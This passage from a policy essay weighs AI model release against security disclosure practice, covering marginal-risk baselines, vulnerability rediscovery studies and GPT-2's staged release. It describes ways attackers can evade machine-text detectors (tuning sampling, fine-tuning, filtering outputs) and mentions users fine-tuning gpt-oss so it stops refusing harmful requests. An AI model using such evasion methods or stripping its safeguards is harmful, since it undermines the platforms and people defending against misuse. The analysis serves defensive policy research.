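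OpenAI also suggested in the comment that if tests showed a model posed a severe risk, the developer could warn the operators of critical infrastructure or limit access through its API before a wide release. It compared this to "responsible disclosure" in security, a term it had dropped in 2019. The comparison works better here than it did for GPT-2, because an electricity company can be warned about a threat and act on the warning. OpenAI gave examples of what defenders might do with the time, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, but it proposed no deadline.

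### The choice of baseline

"Risk without the open model" could mean the risk in a world without modern AI, the risk given every model available today, or the risk if the developer offered the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues allowed any of these comparisons, as long as researchers stated which one they were using. Shevlane and Dafoe had been stricter. They rejected the excuse that someone else will publish, and wanted researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

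An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that with the technology of 2023 there is a 2% chance of a serious attack each year. Ten laboratories then release models one after another, and each model lets attackers do something new that raises the chance by one percentage point. If *R*₀ is the initial risk and *mᵢ* is the amount that release *i* adds, the risk after all ten is

*R*₁₀ = *R*₀ + *m*₁ + … + *m*₁₀ = 2% + 10 × 1% = 12%

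The effect of a rule against adding more than two percentage points of risk depends on the baseline. If every laboratory compared its model with the latest ones available, all ten releases would pass and the risk would rise sixfold. If they compared the resulting risk with its 2023 level instead, only the first two would pass and the risk would stop at 4%.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* uses a similar sum to argue against the whole idea of marginal risk. A footnote corrects the sum for overlap, because a second cause makes no difference if the first would have produced the disaster anyway, and for correlation, because the companies use similar technology. Correlation could matter much more than overlap, which has little effect when the individual risks are small. For example, ten independent 1% risks combine to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, instead of 10%.

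The result changes if the ten models are interchangeable, so that releasing any one of them would raise the chance of an attack by ten percentage points and releasing the other nine would add nothing. Once the first is public, the second laboratory can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. If all ten laboratories decide in the same week, each can report zero by the reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe rejected.

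Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, imagined a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the others took none. Some legal systems would still hold all five liable.

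For a laboratory considering a single release, today's models are the right baseline for predicting its effects, because withholding a copy of something attackers can already download protects hardly anyone. But the existing model must be a real substitute. Williams and colleagues gave three conditions for this: attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They thought the third condition was unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

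A closed model is also a poor baseline for judging an open one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it offers through an API, but nobody can withdraw published weights. If a closed model turns out to help criminals and its developer then fixes it or switches it off, an open model that was "no worse" at release will now be worse, and will still be available.

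Today's models are the wrong baseline for a policy that many laboratories will follow, because each release raises the baseline for the next. The same recommendations call this a "slippery slope". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. A field-wide policy therefore needs a limit on total added risk, measured from a fixed point. Marginal risk is still useful for estimating how much of that limit each release would use up.

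The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, pointed out that a fixed baseline could hold back a developer while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. This is the defector problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

### Marginal risk in company policies

Companies have since extended the argument from publishing weights to protecting closed models. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In some cases, a company could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

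OpenAI's version, from April 2025, required the company to rigorously confirm that the rival's model was dangerous and less protected, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubted that a company could check all this, since rivals do not publish everything about their safeguards and companies struggle to measure even their own. They found it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer or airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

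They also described how such clauses could interact, with one careless company leading all the others to lower their safeguards at once, or each company making small reductions that nobody added up. Later reviews suggest that the concern was reasonable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

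OpenAI applied the marginal test to open weights in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had delayed the release for further safety testing, which included fine-tuning a model for malicious tasks, as an attacker might. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The article objects that this standard keeps changing. Since the release, users have made hundreds of versions that no longer refuse harmful requests.

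The test results support both OpenAI's decision and this objection. On questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biological work, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so gpt-oss seems to have added little. But the best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A comparison with 2023 would have shown how much they had all improved. Neither comparison shows how many people could use good answers to make a weapon.

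Recent proposals mostly keep the marginal-risk approach and try to fix its flaws. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases precautions on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. An open model that exceeds them would need the most testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one well below them would need only light checks. The framework also cautions that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model.

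This scheme is practical because it concentrates effort on the few releases most likely to give attackers something new. But it has the same weakness as the ten-laboratory example. As closed models improve, a given level of ability falls further behind the best of them, so a model that would have needed a full audit one year could qualify for light checks a few years later. That would be reasonable if defences had improved in the meantime, but the gap between open and closed models does not measure whether they have.

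*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for releasing advanced open models. In August 2026, MacCarthy reported in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's new voluntary review of AI models apparently left out those with open weights. Developers of open models can therefore still choose their own baseline.

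## Whether disclosure helps defenders in software

OpenAI and its critics drew different lessons from computer security, but both assumed that publishing a software flaw usually makes people safer, at least once a patch exists. Shevlane and Dafoe largely agreed, partly because software has a constant supply of flaws that attackers can find on their own. Since at least 2004, security researchers have disagreed about what this supply implies. It helps attackers find some flaw easily, but makes them less likely to find the particular one a researcher might publish.

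### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire started from these two slogans, which cannot both be right in every case. His 2004 article sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

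| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army that published the location of its land mines would help the enemy and learn little from outsiders, whereas programmers who publish their code may get help from strangers who find and correct mistakes. Swire attributed this difference mainly to how often an attacker can try. Secrecy works best against a first attack, but anyone can buy a copy of a popular program and probe it thousands of times at almost no cost, so its weaknesses are unlikely to stay hidden.

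Swire thought that disclosure in software sometimes fails to help defenders. The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people. Swire described common situations in which one of these assumptions fails. Publishing a password, for example, helps only the attacker. He expected disclosure to be most useful where a system has many users, nobody can reach the honest users without also reaching the dishonest ones, and nobody can order users to protect themselves. Owners of home computers are in roughly this position.

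Swire's model is harder to apply when disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot, as when a researcher publishes a serious flaw. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a favourable review, called the model "semi-mathematical" because it rates each factor high or low without giving numbers. Someone who puts a flaw in the "information sharing" box still has to work out which side gains more.

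Dave Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's claim that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He argued that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has hacked their computer. This matters for disclosure because an attacker whose victims notice nothing can keep using a secret flaw for a long time.

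### What governments should publish about terrorist targets

Governments face a similar decision when they hold information that could help either terrorists or the people trying to stop them. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) uses game theory to work out when a government should publish such information. It treats information about weaknesses already known to the government separately from data, such as a map of telephone cables, that anyone could analyse to find new ones.

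With the first sort of data, publication speeds up both the government's and the terrorists' search for weaknesses. Shapiro and Siegel found that whether to publish depends mainly on which side searches more efficiently. If the government and its outside helpers find and repair weaknesses much faster, terrorists gain little by continuing to look. Shapiro and Siegel thought the government's side was usually that much faster, because small underground groups have few analysts.

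One of their examples was a study of the fingerprint system at US borders. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used published performance figures for fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade the system by making their prints less clear. They also found that scanning more fingers from anyone with poor prints would counter this, even if terrorists knew about it. The government could not easily have obtained this advice in private, because the system's managers had never considered the problem and so had no reason to consult these researchers.

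Publishing a weakness the government already knows about makes terrorists more likely to know about it, but may also make an attack less likely to succeed. If *k* is the chance that terrorists know about a target and *s* is the chance that an attack on it would succeed, publication helps when it lowers *k* × *s*.

Shapiro and Siegel contrasted trains carrying dangerous chemicals through Washington, which anyone can see, with an imagined airport test that misses a certain explosive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing either weakness would raise *k*, the chance that terrorists know about it, to 100% but cut *s*, the chance that an attack using it succeeds, from 50% to 30%. If *k* was already 80% for the trains, *k* × *s* falls from 40% to 30%. If *k* was only 5% for the airport test, *k* × *s* rises from 2.5% to 30%.

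They also thought publicity could make companies spend more on protection. The owner of a chemical plant may otherwise spend too little, because an attack would harm many people whose losses the owner does not have to cover. After the attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator left some weapons out of its security rules for power plants because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. People who report software flaws also complain that vendors avoid spending on security. However, a power company may need months to replace a large transformer, so publicizing a weakness there can leave the target exposed for longer than publicizing a typical software flaw would.

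### Rescorla's challenge

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla argued that it might be better for a researcher who finds a software flaw to tell no one. Even advocates of coordinated disclosure think the researcher should report the flaw so that the vendor can patch it.

His reason was that announcing a patch tells attackers that the flaw exists, and many users take months to install the patch. If the researcher stays silent, there may be no attacks at all. Silence does harm only if an attacker later finds the same flaw and uses it in secret. Rescorla assumed that anyone who rediscovered a flaw would be an attacker, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

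Let *p* be the chance of rediscovery, *S* the harm from secret use, and *U* the harm from public use, meaning attacks between the announcement and the time users install the patch. Disclosure causes harm *U* for certain. Silence causes none if nobody rediscovers the flaw. If an attacker does, people suffer *S* and then *U* as well, because the flaw eventually comes to light and the vendor has to announce a patch anyway. Disclosure therefore lowers expected harm only if

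*p* (*S* + *U*) > *U*

which is the same as

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *U*

Disclosure helps defenders if the chance of independent discovery times the harm of secret use is greater than the harm of public use times the chance that silence would have avoided that harm. The table shows this calculation for two invented cases that differ only in how quickly users install the patch.

| Illustrative figures | Slow patching | Fast patching |
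|---|---|---|
| Chance of rediscovery, *p* | 20% | 20% |
| Harm from secret use, *S* | $4 million | $4 million |
| Harm from public use, *U* | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected harm with silence, *p* (*S* + *U*) | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected harm with disclosure, *U* | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Less harmful choice | Silence | Disclosure |

Rescorla recognised this himself, and wrote that wider use of automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive.

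Rescorla then tried to estimate *p* from a public database of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should find fewer of them as a program aged. He found no clear sign of such a decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, and only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. If the supply is practically endless, *p* is close to zero and disclosure nearly always does harm.

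He did get a downward curve when he pooled all the flaws, though he knew this method would exaggerate the decline. The curve implies that researchers find half of the remaining flaws in a little under three years, and that each one has about a 6% chance of being found in the next three months.

Rescorla also argued that disclosure might not be worthwhile even if someone would eventually find every flaw. Silence would then add a period of secret use, but it would also delay the harm that follows disclosure, and people would rather suffer harm later than now. Economists usually discount future costs by 3% to 12% a year. At those rates, secret use would have to add 12% to 52% to the total harm before disclosure was worthwhile. Rescorla doubted that it added that much, partly because some observers thought that secret flaws came to light after about a month.

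Other security specialists disputed Rescorla's assumptions. One mailing-list reader told him that different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the rate of rediscovery was an open question. Benjamin Franz objected on Bugtraq that a single major exploit may do as much damage as thousands or even millions of small ones, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of harm. Rescorla had repeated his analysis with only the most severe flaws and found that the supply declined even more slowly, but he was measuring how often people find such flaws, not how much damage they do. A researcher who finds an unusually dangerous flaw should put that flaw's own costs into the condition instead of an average.

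### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2005, Andy Ozment answered Rescorla in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* by looking for actual cases of rediscovery. He used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside people with reporting 182 vulnerabilities. For 14 of them (7.7%), he confirmed that two or three people had found the flaw independently while Microsoft was still working on the patch. He thought the true figure was higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone who reported a flaw.

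Ozment suggested several reasons why researchers would find the same flaws. Many use similar tools, and when someone discovers a new type of mistake, others look for it in popular programs. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software that handles images. Searching for the same type of flaw makes rediscovery more likely than it would be if people found flaws in random order, as Rescorla had assumed.

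Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch, so Ozment's 7.7% is close to the 6% implied by Rescorla's pooled curve. They disagreed mainly about how to interpret such a number. Rescorla thought it overestimated a rate that might be near zero, while Ozment had found documented cases.

Ozment also studied OpenBSD 2.2, an operating system whose developers keep detailed records of every change. After 30 months, researchers had found 39 flaws, and two statistical models that fitted the data gave estimates of about 4 to 11 still undiscovered. He cautioned that other models might fit equally well. A later study with more data found that the number of undiscovered flaws shrank, but more slowly than he had estimated.

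In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, published a study based on data that outsiders rarely see. According to Federal Times, it covered more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, about 40% of which were still unknown to the public. A government might keep flaws like these for spying. They lasted 6.9 years on average, as The Intercept (2017) reported, although a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones. After a year, outsiders had found only about 5.7% of a given stockpile, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

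RAND's rediscovery rate for a whole year is lower than Ozment's for a few months, probably because they measured different things. Ozment counted flaws that people had chosen to report in some of the world's most popular software, where many others were also looking. RAND's flaws came from exploit developers, who have good reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. RAND's report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, also counts a flaw as rediscovered only if someone else both finds and discloses it, which excludes any flaw that another government found and kept secret.

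Rescorla's condition depends on the chance that an attacker will find a flaw that an honest researcher already knows about. Neither study measured exactly that, but their two rates give a rough idea of how demanding the condition is. At 7.7%, secret use would have to do about 12 times as much harm as public use before disclosure was worthwhile, and at 5.7%, nearly 17 times as much.

If outsiders found 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, they would find about 44% within ten years, and secret use would then need to do only about 1.3 times as much harm. This assumes a constant rate, which RAND did not show, but attackers have many chances to find a flaw that can survive for a decade.

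The long lifetimes also weaken Rescorla's argument that secret flaws become known within about a month. If an attacker can use a flaw for years without anyone noticing, as Aitel's objection to Swire suggests, *S* may be much larger than Rescorla assumed. However, the average lifetime may be lower outside RAND's collection. Brown, of the security company Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience it was closer to one year.

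US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell vendors about flaws they could otherwise use for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even an honest review would rarely choose disclosure. An agency that wants to use a flaw also has a reason to stay silent that an independent researcher doesn't have.

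Low rediscovery rates suggest that a short embargo is fairly safe, as long as nobody is already exploiting the flaw. At RAND's rate, the chance that outsiders will find a flaw during a 90-day embargo is only about 1.4%. Even Ozment's higher figure suggests that most flaws remain private while the vendor writes a patch. The same low rates also make it hard to justify disclosing flaws at all.

### Faster patches and more attacks

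Many researchers believe that publicity shames vendors into making better software. Rescorla left this argument for disclosure out of his calculation and knew of no good evidence for it. Ashish Arora and colleagues supplied some evidence on a narrower question, whether publicity makes vendors patch reported flaws. According to Ozment, their 2004 work compared flaws that researchers had published immediately with flaws they had first reported privately. Vendors patched the published flaws faster and were more likely to patch them at all. But attackers also exploited those flaws more often, so publication may still have done more harm than good.

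Arora and colleagues also modelled an organisation like CERT/CC that sets a deadline for vendors. Without a deadline, a vendor works too slowly, because it pays for a rushed patch while its customers suffer most of the harm from a late one. In the model, a deadline shorter than the vendor would choose worked better than either immediate publication or permanent secrecy. Ozment complained that they had not properly weighed the harm from early publication against the chance that someone else would find the same flaw, even though fear of such rediscovery was the reason for having a deadline.

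Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan used game theory in 2005 and concluded that no single disclosure deadline suits every flaw, because the best deadline depends on the risk, the number of users and how hard the patch is to write. If several vendors have the same flaw, no policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it. Their analysis supports CERT/CC's flexible deadline and weakens the case for a fixed rule like Project Zero's, though vendors can predict a fixed rule more easily.

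A vendor's quick patch helps little if users do not install it. Rescorla cited research showing that many computers remained vulnerable months after an announcement, although people acted faster when attacks were widespread, as they did with the Code Red worm. Attackers can work much faster. Federal Times reported that the exploit developers in RAND's study needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

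A developer who could identify the flaw by studying the patch might therefore have a working exploit before the end of the 30 days Project Zero allows for installing the patch. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers already worked this way. If so, delaying the details protects users mainly from attackers who can't identify the flaw from the patch.

These measurements all predate AI models that could find and exploit flaws on a large scale. Such models could make it more likely that someone else rediscovers a flaw, which favours disclosure. They could also shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw after a patch is released, which favours silence unless users patch faster too.

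### Publishing attack tools

GPT-2's weights resemble an exploit more than a flaw, so releasing them is most like publishing a finished attack tool, which security researchers also do. The week after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Endgame, a security company that joined Elastic in 2019, defended this practice. Endgame's researchers had worked with OpenAI on the 2018 report about malicious uses of AI.

Elastic's *Why we release our security research* describes two of Endgame's releases. One was a training environment in which a program learned, by trial and error, to alter malware until a detection model no longer recognised it. The other, EMBER, was a dataset for training such detection models, published with a working model. The company acknowledged that EMBER could help an attacker because it showed how a modern malware detector worked.

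Endgame gave several reasons for publishing anyway. The detection model in its training environment resembled commercial products but did not copy any, and the company published the best defence it knew along with the attack. It also thought attackers had much easier and cheaper ways to avoid detection. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, few attackers would have gained much from the release, while researchers could use it to find weaknesses in their own detectors.

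Endgame recommended that researchers debate a release beforehand with people who have no stake in it, warn anyone it might affect, and give them generous time to respond. These conditions make its releases look more like coordinated disclosure than full disclosure.

The main objection to publishing attack tools is that they let many more people attack. Rescorla cited a study by Browne and colleagues which found that intrusions stayed fairly low while only a description of a flaw was available, but rose dramatically once someone released a tool to exploit it. A good description is often enough for a defender to fix a flaw, but an unskilled attacker may need the tool.

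This evidence counts less against Endgame's releases than against ready-made exploits for a particular product. Endgame demonstrated a general weakness in a type of defence, and Rescorla exempted research on new classes of vulnerability from his argument. He mainly criticised the routine publication of individual flaws of familiar kinds. A tool that shows defenders a problem they had not considered can be worth releasing, even if a tool that exploits a known, unpatched flaw is not.

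Endgame did not extend its defence to every AI model. Like EFF, it thought nobody could patch people's tendency to be fooled by convincing text, images or audio, and it added that there would always be "unpatched" people new to the internet. It thought unskilled hackers should probably not have the full GPT-2. Endgame proposed that researchers who considered a model dangerous could submit it to reviewers. If the reviewers agreed that it was dangerous, they would publish a report on the model and on ways to reduce the harm.

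Software experience is therefore good evidence for a limited version of the premise. Telling a vendor about a flaw and setting a deadline gets patches written, and the risk that someone else will find the flaw during a short embargo seems low. Whether the announcement prevents more attacks than it causes depends on how fast users install the patch, and Rescorla's objection still applies wherever they are slow. The teams that published GPT-2's rivals needed a stronger claim, that releasing a working tool to everyone helps defenders more than attackers. Security researchers have much less evidence for that, and at least one company that published such tools did not think the claim held for GPT-2.

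## What the GPT-2 record shows about defence, replication and delay

While OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2, it and its partners studied how well software could detect the model's writing, who else could build such a model, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already public. Their results help check some of the claims both sides had borrowed from computer security. They help show whether defenders had anything like a patch, who would have had the model without OpenAI's help, and what the nine-month delay achieved.

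### Detection as a patch

The closest thing to a patch for GPT-2 was software that could distinguish its writing from a person's. A website could run such a detector on every post, as an email provider runs a spam filter, without its readers having to do anything.

In May 2019, OpenAI published a simple detector of GPT-2 text, based only on how often single words and pairs of words appeared. According to Solaiman and colleagues, when each word was sampled from the models' full vocabulary, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was 93% to 97% when each word was sampled from only the 40 most probable.

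By November OpenAI had built a better detector from the language model RoBERTa. It was right about 95% of the time on texts of roughly 350 words, half written by people and half by the largest GPT-2. It was less accurate on shorter texts, reaching 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many comments and social media posts.

The 95% also depended on the detector's training examples. When OpenAI trained it on text in which the largest model had picked each word from the 40 most likely, it scored 99% on similar text but about 50%, no better than chance, on text generated without that limit. When OpenAI instead trained it on examples with a varying cut-off for improbable words, it scored 94% to 97% on every kind of text tried. OpenAI could therefore detect an attacker's text without knowing the exact settings used, as long as it had anticipated the general range.

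An attacker can also change the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used the original GPT-2 to detect the resulting text, accuracy dropped to 76%. The drop was from 83% to 85% on text from the unaltered model, not from 95%, because this was an earlier and weaker detection method. Training the later detector on a mixture of examples made it better at recognising fine-tuned text too.

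Zellers and colleagues measured how much detection accuracy depends on whether the generator or the detector is larger. They trained three sizes of Grover and used each to detect articles generated by all three.

| Size of the detector | Articles by the 1.5-billion-parameter Grover | Articles by the 355-million-parameter Grover | Articles by the 124-million-parameter Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
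| 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

A defender using the largest model did well against every attacker, but one using the smallest model either missed many of the largest model's articles or wrongly flagged many articles written by people.

The 91.6% accuracy also depended on the defender having 5,000 of the adversary's articles to learn from. When Zellers and colleagues gave the detector between 16 and 256 articles by the largest Grover model and made up the rest with articles by the middle-sized one, accuracy was around 78%. Without the substitute articles, it stayed near 50%. A defender would be in roughly this position at the start of a new disinformation campaign, since a social network cannot collect thousands of the campaign's articles before they are published.

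Attackers can make detection harder by adjusting how freely the generator chooses words. Zellers and colleagues found that detection was hardest when the generator chose from words that together made up 94% to 98% of the probability.

OpenAI also warned that attackers could generate many texts and keep only those that pass a detector. Zellers and colleagues tried something similar and found that it did not work well for long articles. It might work better for short posts, which are harder to classify.

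People and software also make different mistakes. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study by Ippolito and others in which human raters had the most trouble recognising generated text when it used only the most probable words, which is the kind software catches most easily. An attacker who wants to fool readers may therefore have to use text that software can easily detect. In another study they cite, software that highlighted suspicious words raised untrained people's accuracy at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%.

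### What 95% accuracy means on a large website

OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to be useful on a website. An accuracy of 95% would probably be too low because most posts on a website come from people, whereas half the texts in OpenAI's test came from a machine.

Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are machine-written, and that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds.

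| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95%, the detector catches nearly all the machine-written posts but accuses five people for each one it catches. If *a* is the accuracy and *b* is the share of posts that are machine-written, the share of correct flags is

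*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

A detector's flags become less reliable as machine-written posts become rarer. If only 0.1% of posts were machine-written, about half of those flagged by even the 99.9% detector would be the work of people. Flags would therefore have been least reliable in 2019, when hardly anyone was using language models to deceive people and advance preparation would have been most valuable.

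When OpenAI released the full model in November, it also wrote that a 95% detection rate was too low for its own detector to be used alone, and recommended combining it with human judgment, public education and information about how accounts behave. The Grover team cautioned on its project page, *Grover*, that its detector might do worse in practice than in experiments, and that both missing machine-written text and flagging human-written text had serious consequences.

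However, a website can judge many posts together. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, pointed out that a detector can be useful even if it misses nearly all machine-written posts, as long as it almost never flags human ones. Suppose it catches only 2% of a campaign's posts and wrongly flags 0.01% of human posts. If a network of accounts published 5,000 machine-written posts, the detector would flag about 100 of them. In 5,000 posts by ordinary people, it would usually flag one or none. An investigator could then examine the suspicious accounts. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts instead, the ordinary accounts would collect about 250 flags, and the method would be useless.

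Large websites already caught most abuse by means other than analysing the text. Solaiman and colleagues list some of the signals, including how long an account takes to write a post, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. These work whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Solaiman and colleagues found companies' heavy reliance on these signals somewhat reassuring, because a better text generator would not defeat them by itself. They also expected a perfect generator to leave nothing in the text for a detector to find.

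This weakens the claim that defenders needed GPT-2's weights. The weights were useful for research on detection, but the defence that platforms relied on most depended little on them. It also makes the comparison with a patch less apt. A patch removes a flaw, while a detector only identifies text as machine-written, and such text can be true. Some news websites were already publishing automatically written business reports in 2019. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detector relied mostly on patterns of wording and did not check articles against evidence.

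Detection did not improve steadily after GPT-2. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector for text from newer models. In its tests, the detector caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. On the imaginary website, it would have flagged 2,600 machine-written posts and 89,100 human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Some commercial detectors have since done far better. The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several and found that the best made almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. Error rates that low would largely solve the base-rate problem. But by then many people were using language models for ordinary emails, essays and reports, so a machine's help in writing something was much weaker evidence that the author meant to deceive anyone.

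### Who could have built GPT-2 anyway

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month NVIDIA trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest version of GPT-2. Cost and difficulty were not stopping well-equipped laboratories from building such models.

The number of copies may have been higher. OpenAI said that talking to other organisations about them was difficult because the systems were private and it was often unclear whom to ask. It also could not count any group that kept its copy secret.

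But the groups that OpenAI spoke with would not necessarily have misused the model, and their success is weak evidence of what a spammer could do. For most people, the important question was whether anyone with a copy would publish it. Nobody had by 20 August, and several groups had chosen to be careful. The software company Hugging Face, for example, decided not to release the large model behind its chatbot demonstration.

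This restraint ended later that month, when Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy. OpenAI waited about ten more weeks to release its own model, so its delay kept models of this size from the general public for a little over six months rather than nearly nine. Those last weeks let OpenAI finish demonstrating a staged release, but they could have prevented very little misuse.

When OpenAI released the full model, Solaiman and colleagues rejected "security through obscurity" as a reason to wait. Taken literally, their reasoning would have ruled out any delay, because OpenAI had described GPT-2 in a paper on the first day. The delay made sense only as a way to keep the model from people who couldn't build their own, so there was no reason to continue it once someone else had released one.

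Solaiman and colleagues sort potential attackers into three tiers, and the delay affected each differently. Unskilled people, the lowest tier, can do damage when someone gives them a system that is easy to use. In 2016, for example, internet trolls bombarded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages until it repeated them. GPT-2 came as a trained model without a finished interface, which made it harder for such people to use. But in May 2019 a developer put the newly released version on a public website where anyone could type an opening and get a continuation.

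People in the middle tier, who could program, had tools to build on because some programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord and shared their code. These tools had harmless uses, but malicious groups organised on the same services. Solaiman and colleagues thought that turning such a tool into a working part of a malicious operation would be slow, and saw little immediate risk.

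The state-sponsored and other well-funded groups in the top tier were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and they were the hardest to monitor. OpenAI decided it could not devote significant resources to fighting them and left that work mainly to governments and specialist companies. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

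The tiers show that the delay mainly hindered people who, as OpenAI later discovered, had given little sign that they were about to misuse the model. It did little to stop those most likely to misuse it. OpenAI could not have known this in February, and finding out was one of the benefits of waiting.

### How convincing readers found GPT-2

The credibility of GPT-2's writing was central to OpenAI's concern, and the delay gave others time to measure it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, a nonprofit, gave people news stories written by GPT-2 and asked how credible they were. In one early group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might.

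Showing only a model's best outputs makes it look better than it is. In a comparison of model sizes, the researchers used the opening of a real *Times* article to generate 20 continuations with each model and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article.

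Kreps and McCain then ran a test without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score out of 10.

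| Model | Average credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though 19 people gave the largest full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next model down. Many readers noticed mistakes, such as a reference to two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some who noticed errors or missing sources still rated the story plausible. A number suspected fake news, but nobody who answered the open-ended question thought a machine had written the story.

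The surveys measured readers' first impressions of a single story on one topic. They did not test whether readers changed their minds, remembered the story later or shared it. The participants were also better educated than the average American, which Kreps and McCain thought might have made them more critical. Even so, the results indicate that readers in 2019 could not protect themselves simply by paying attention.

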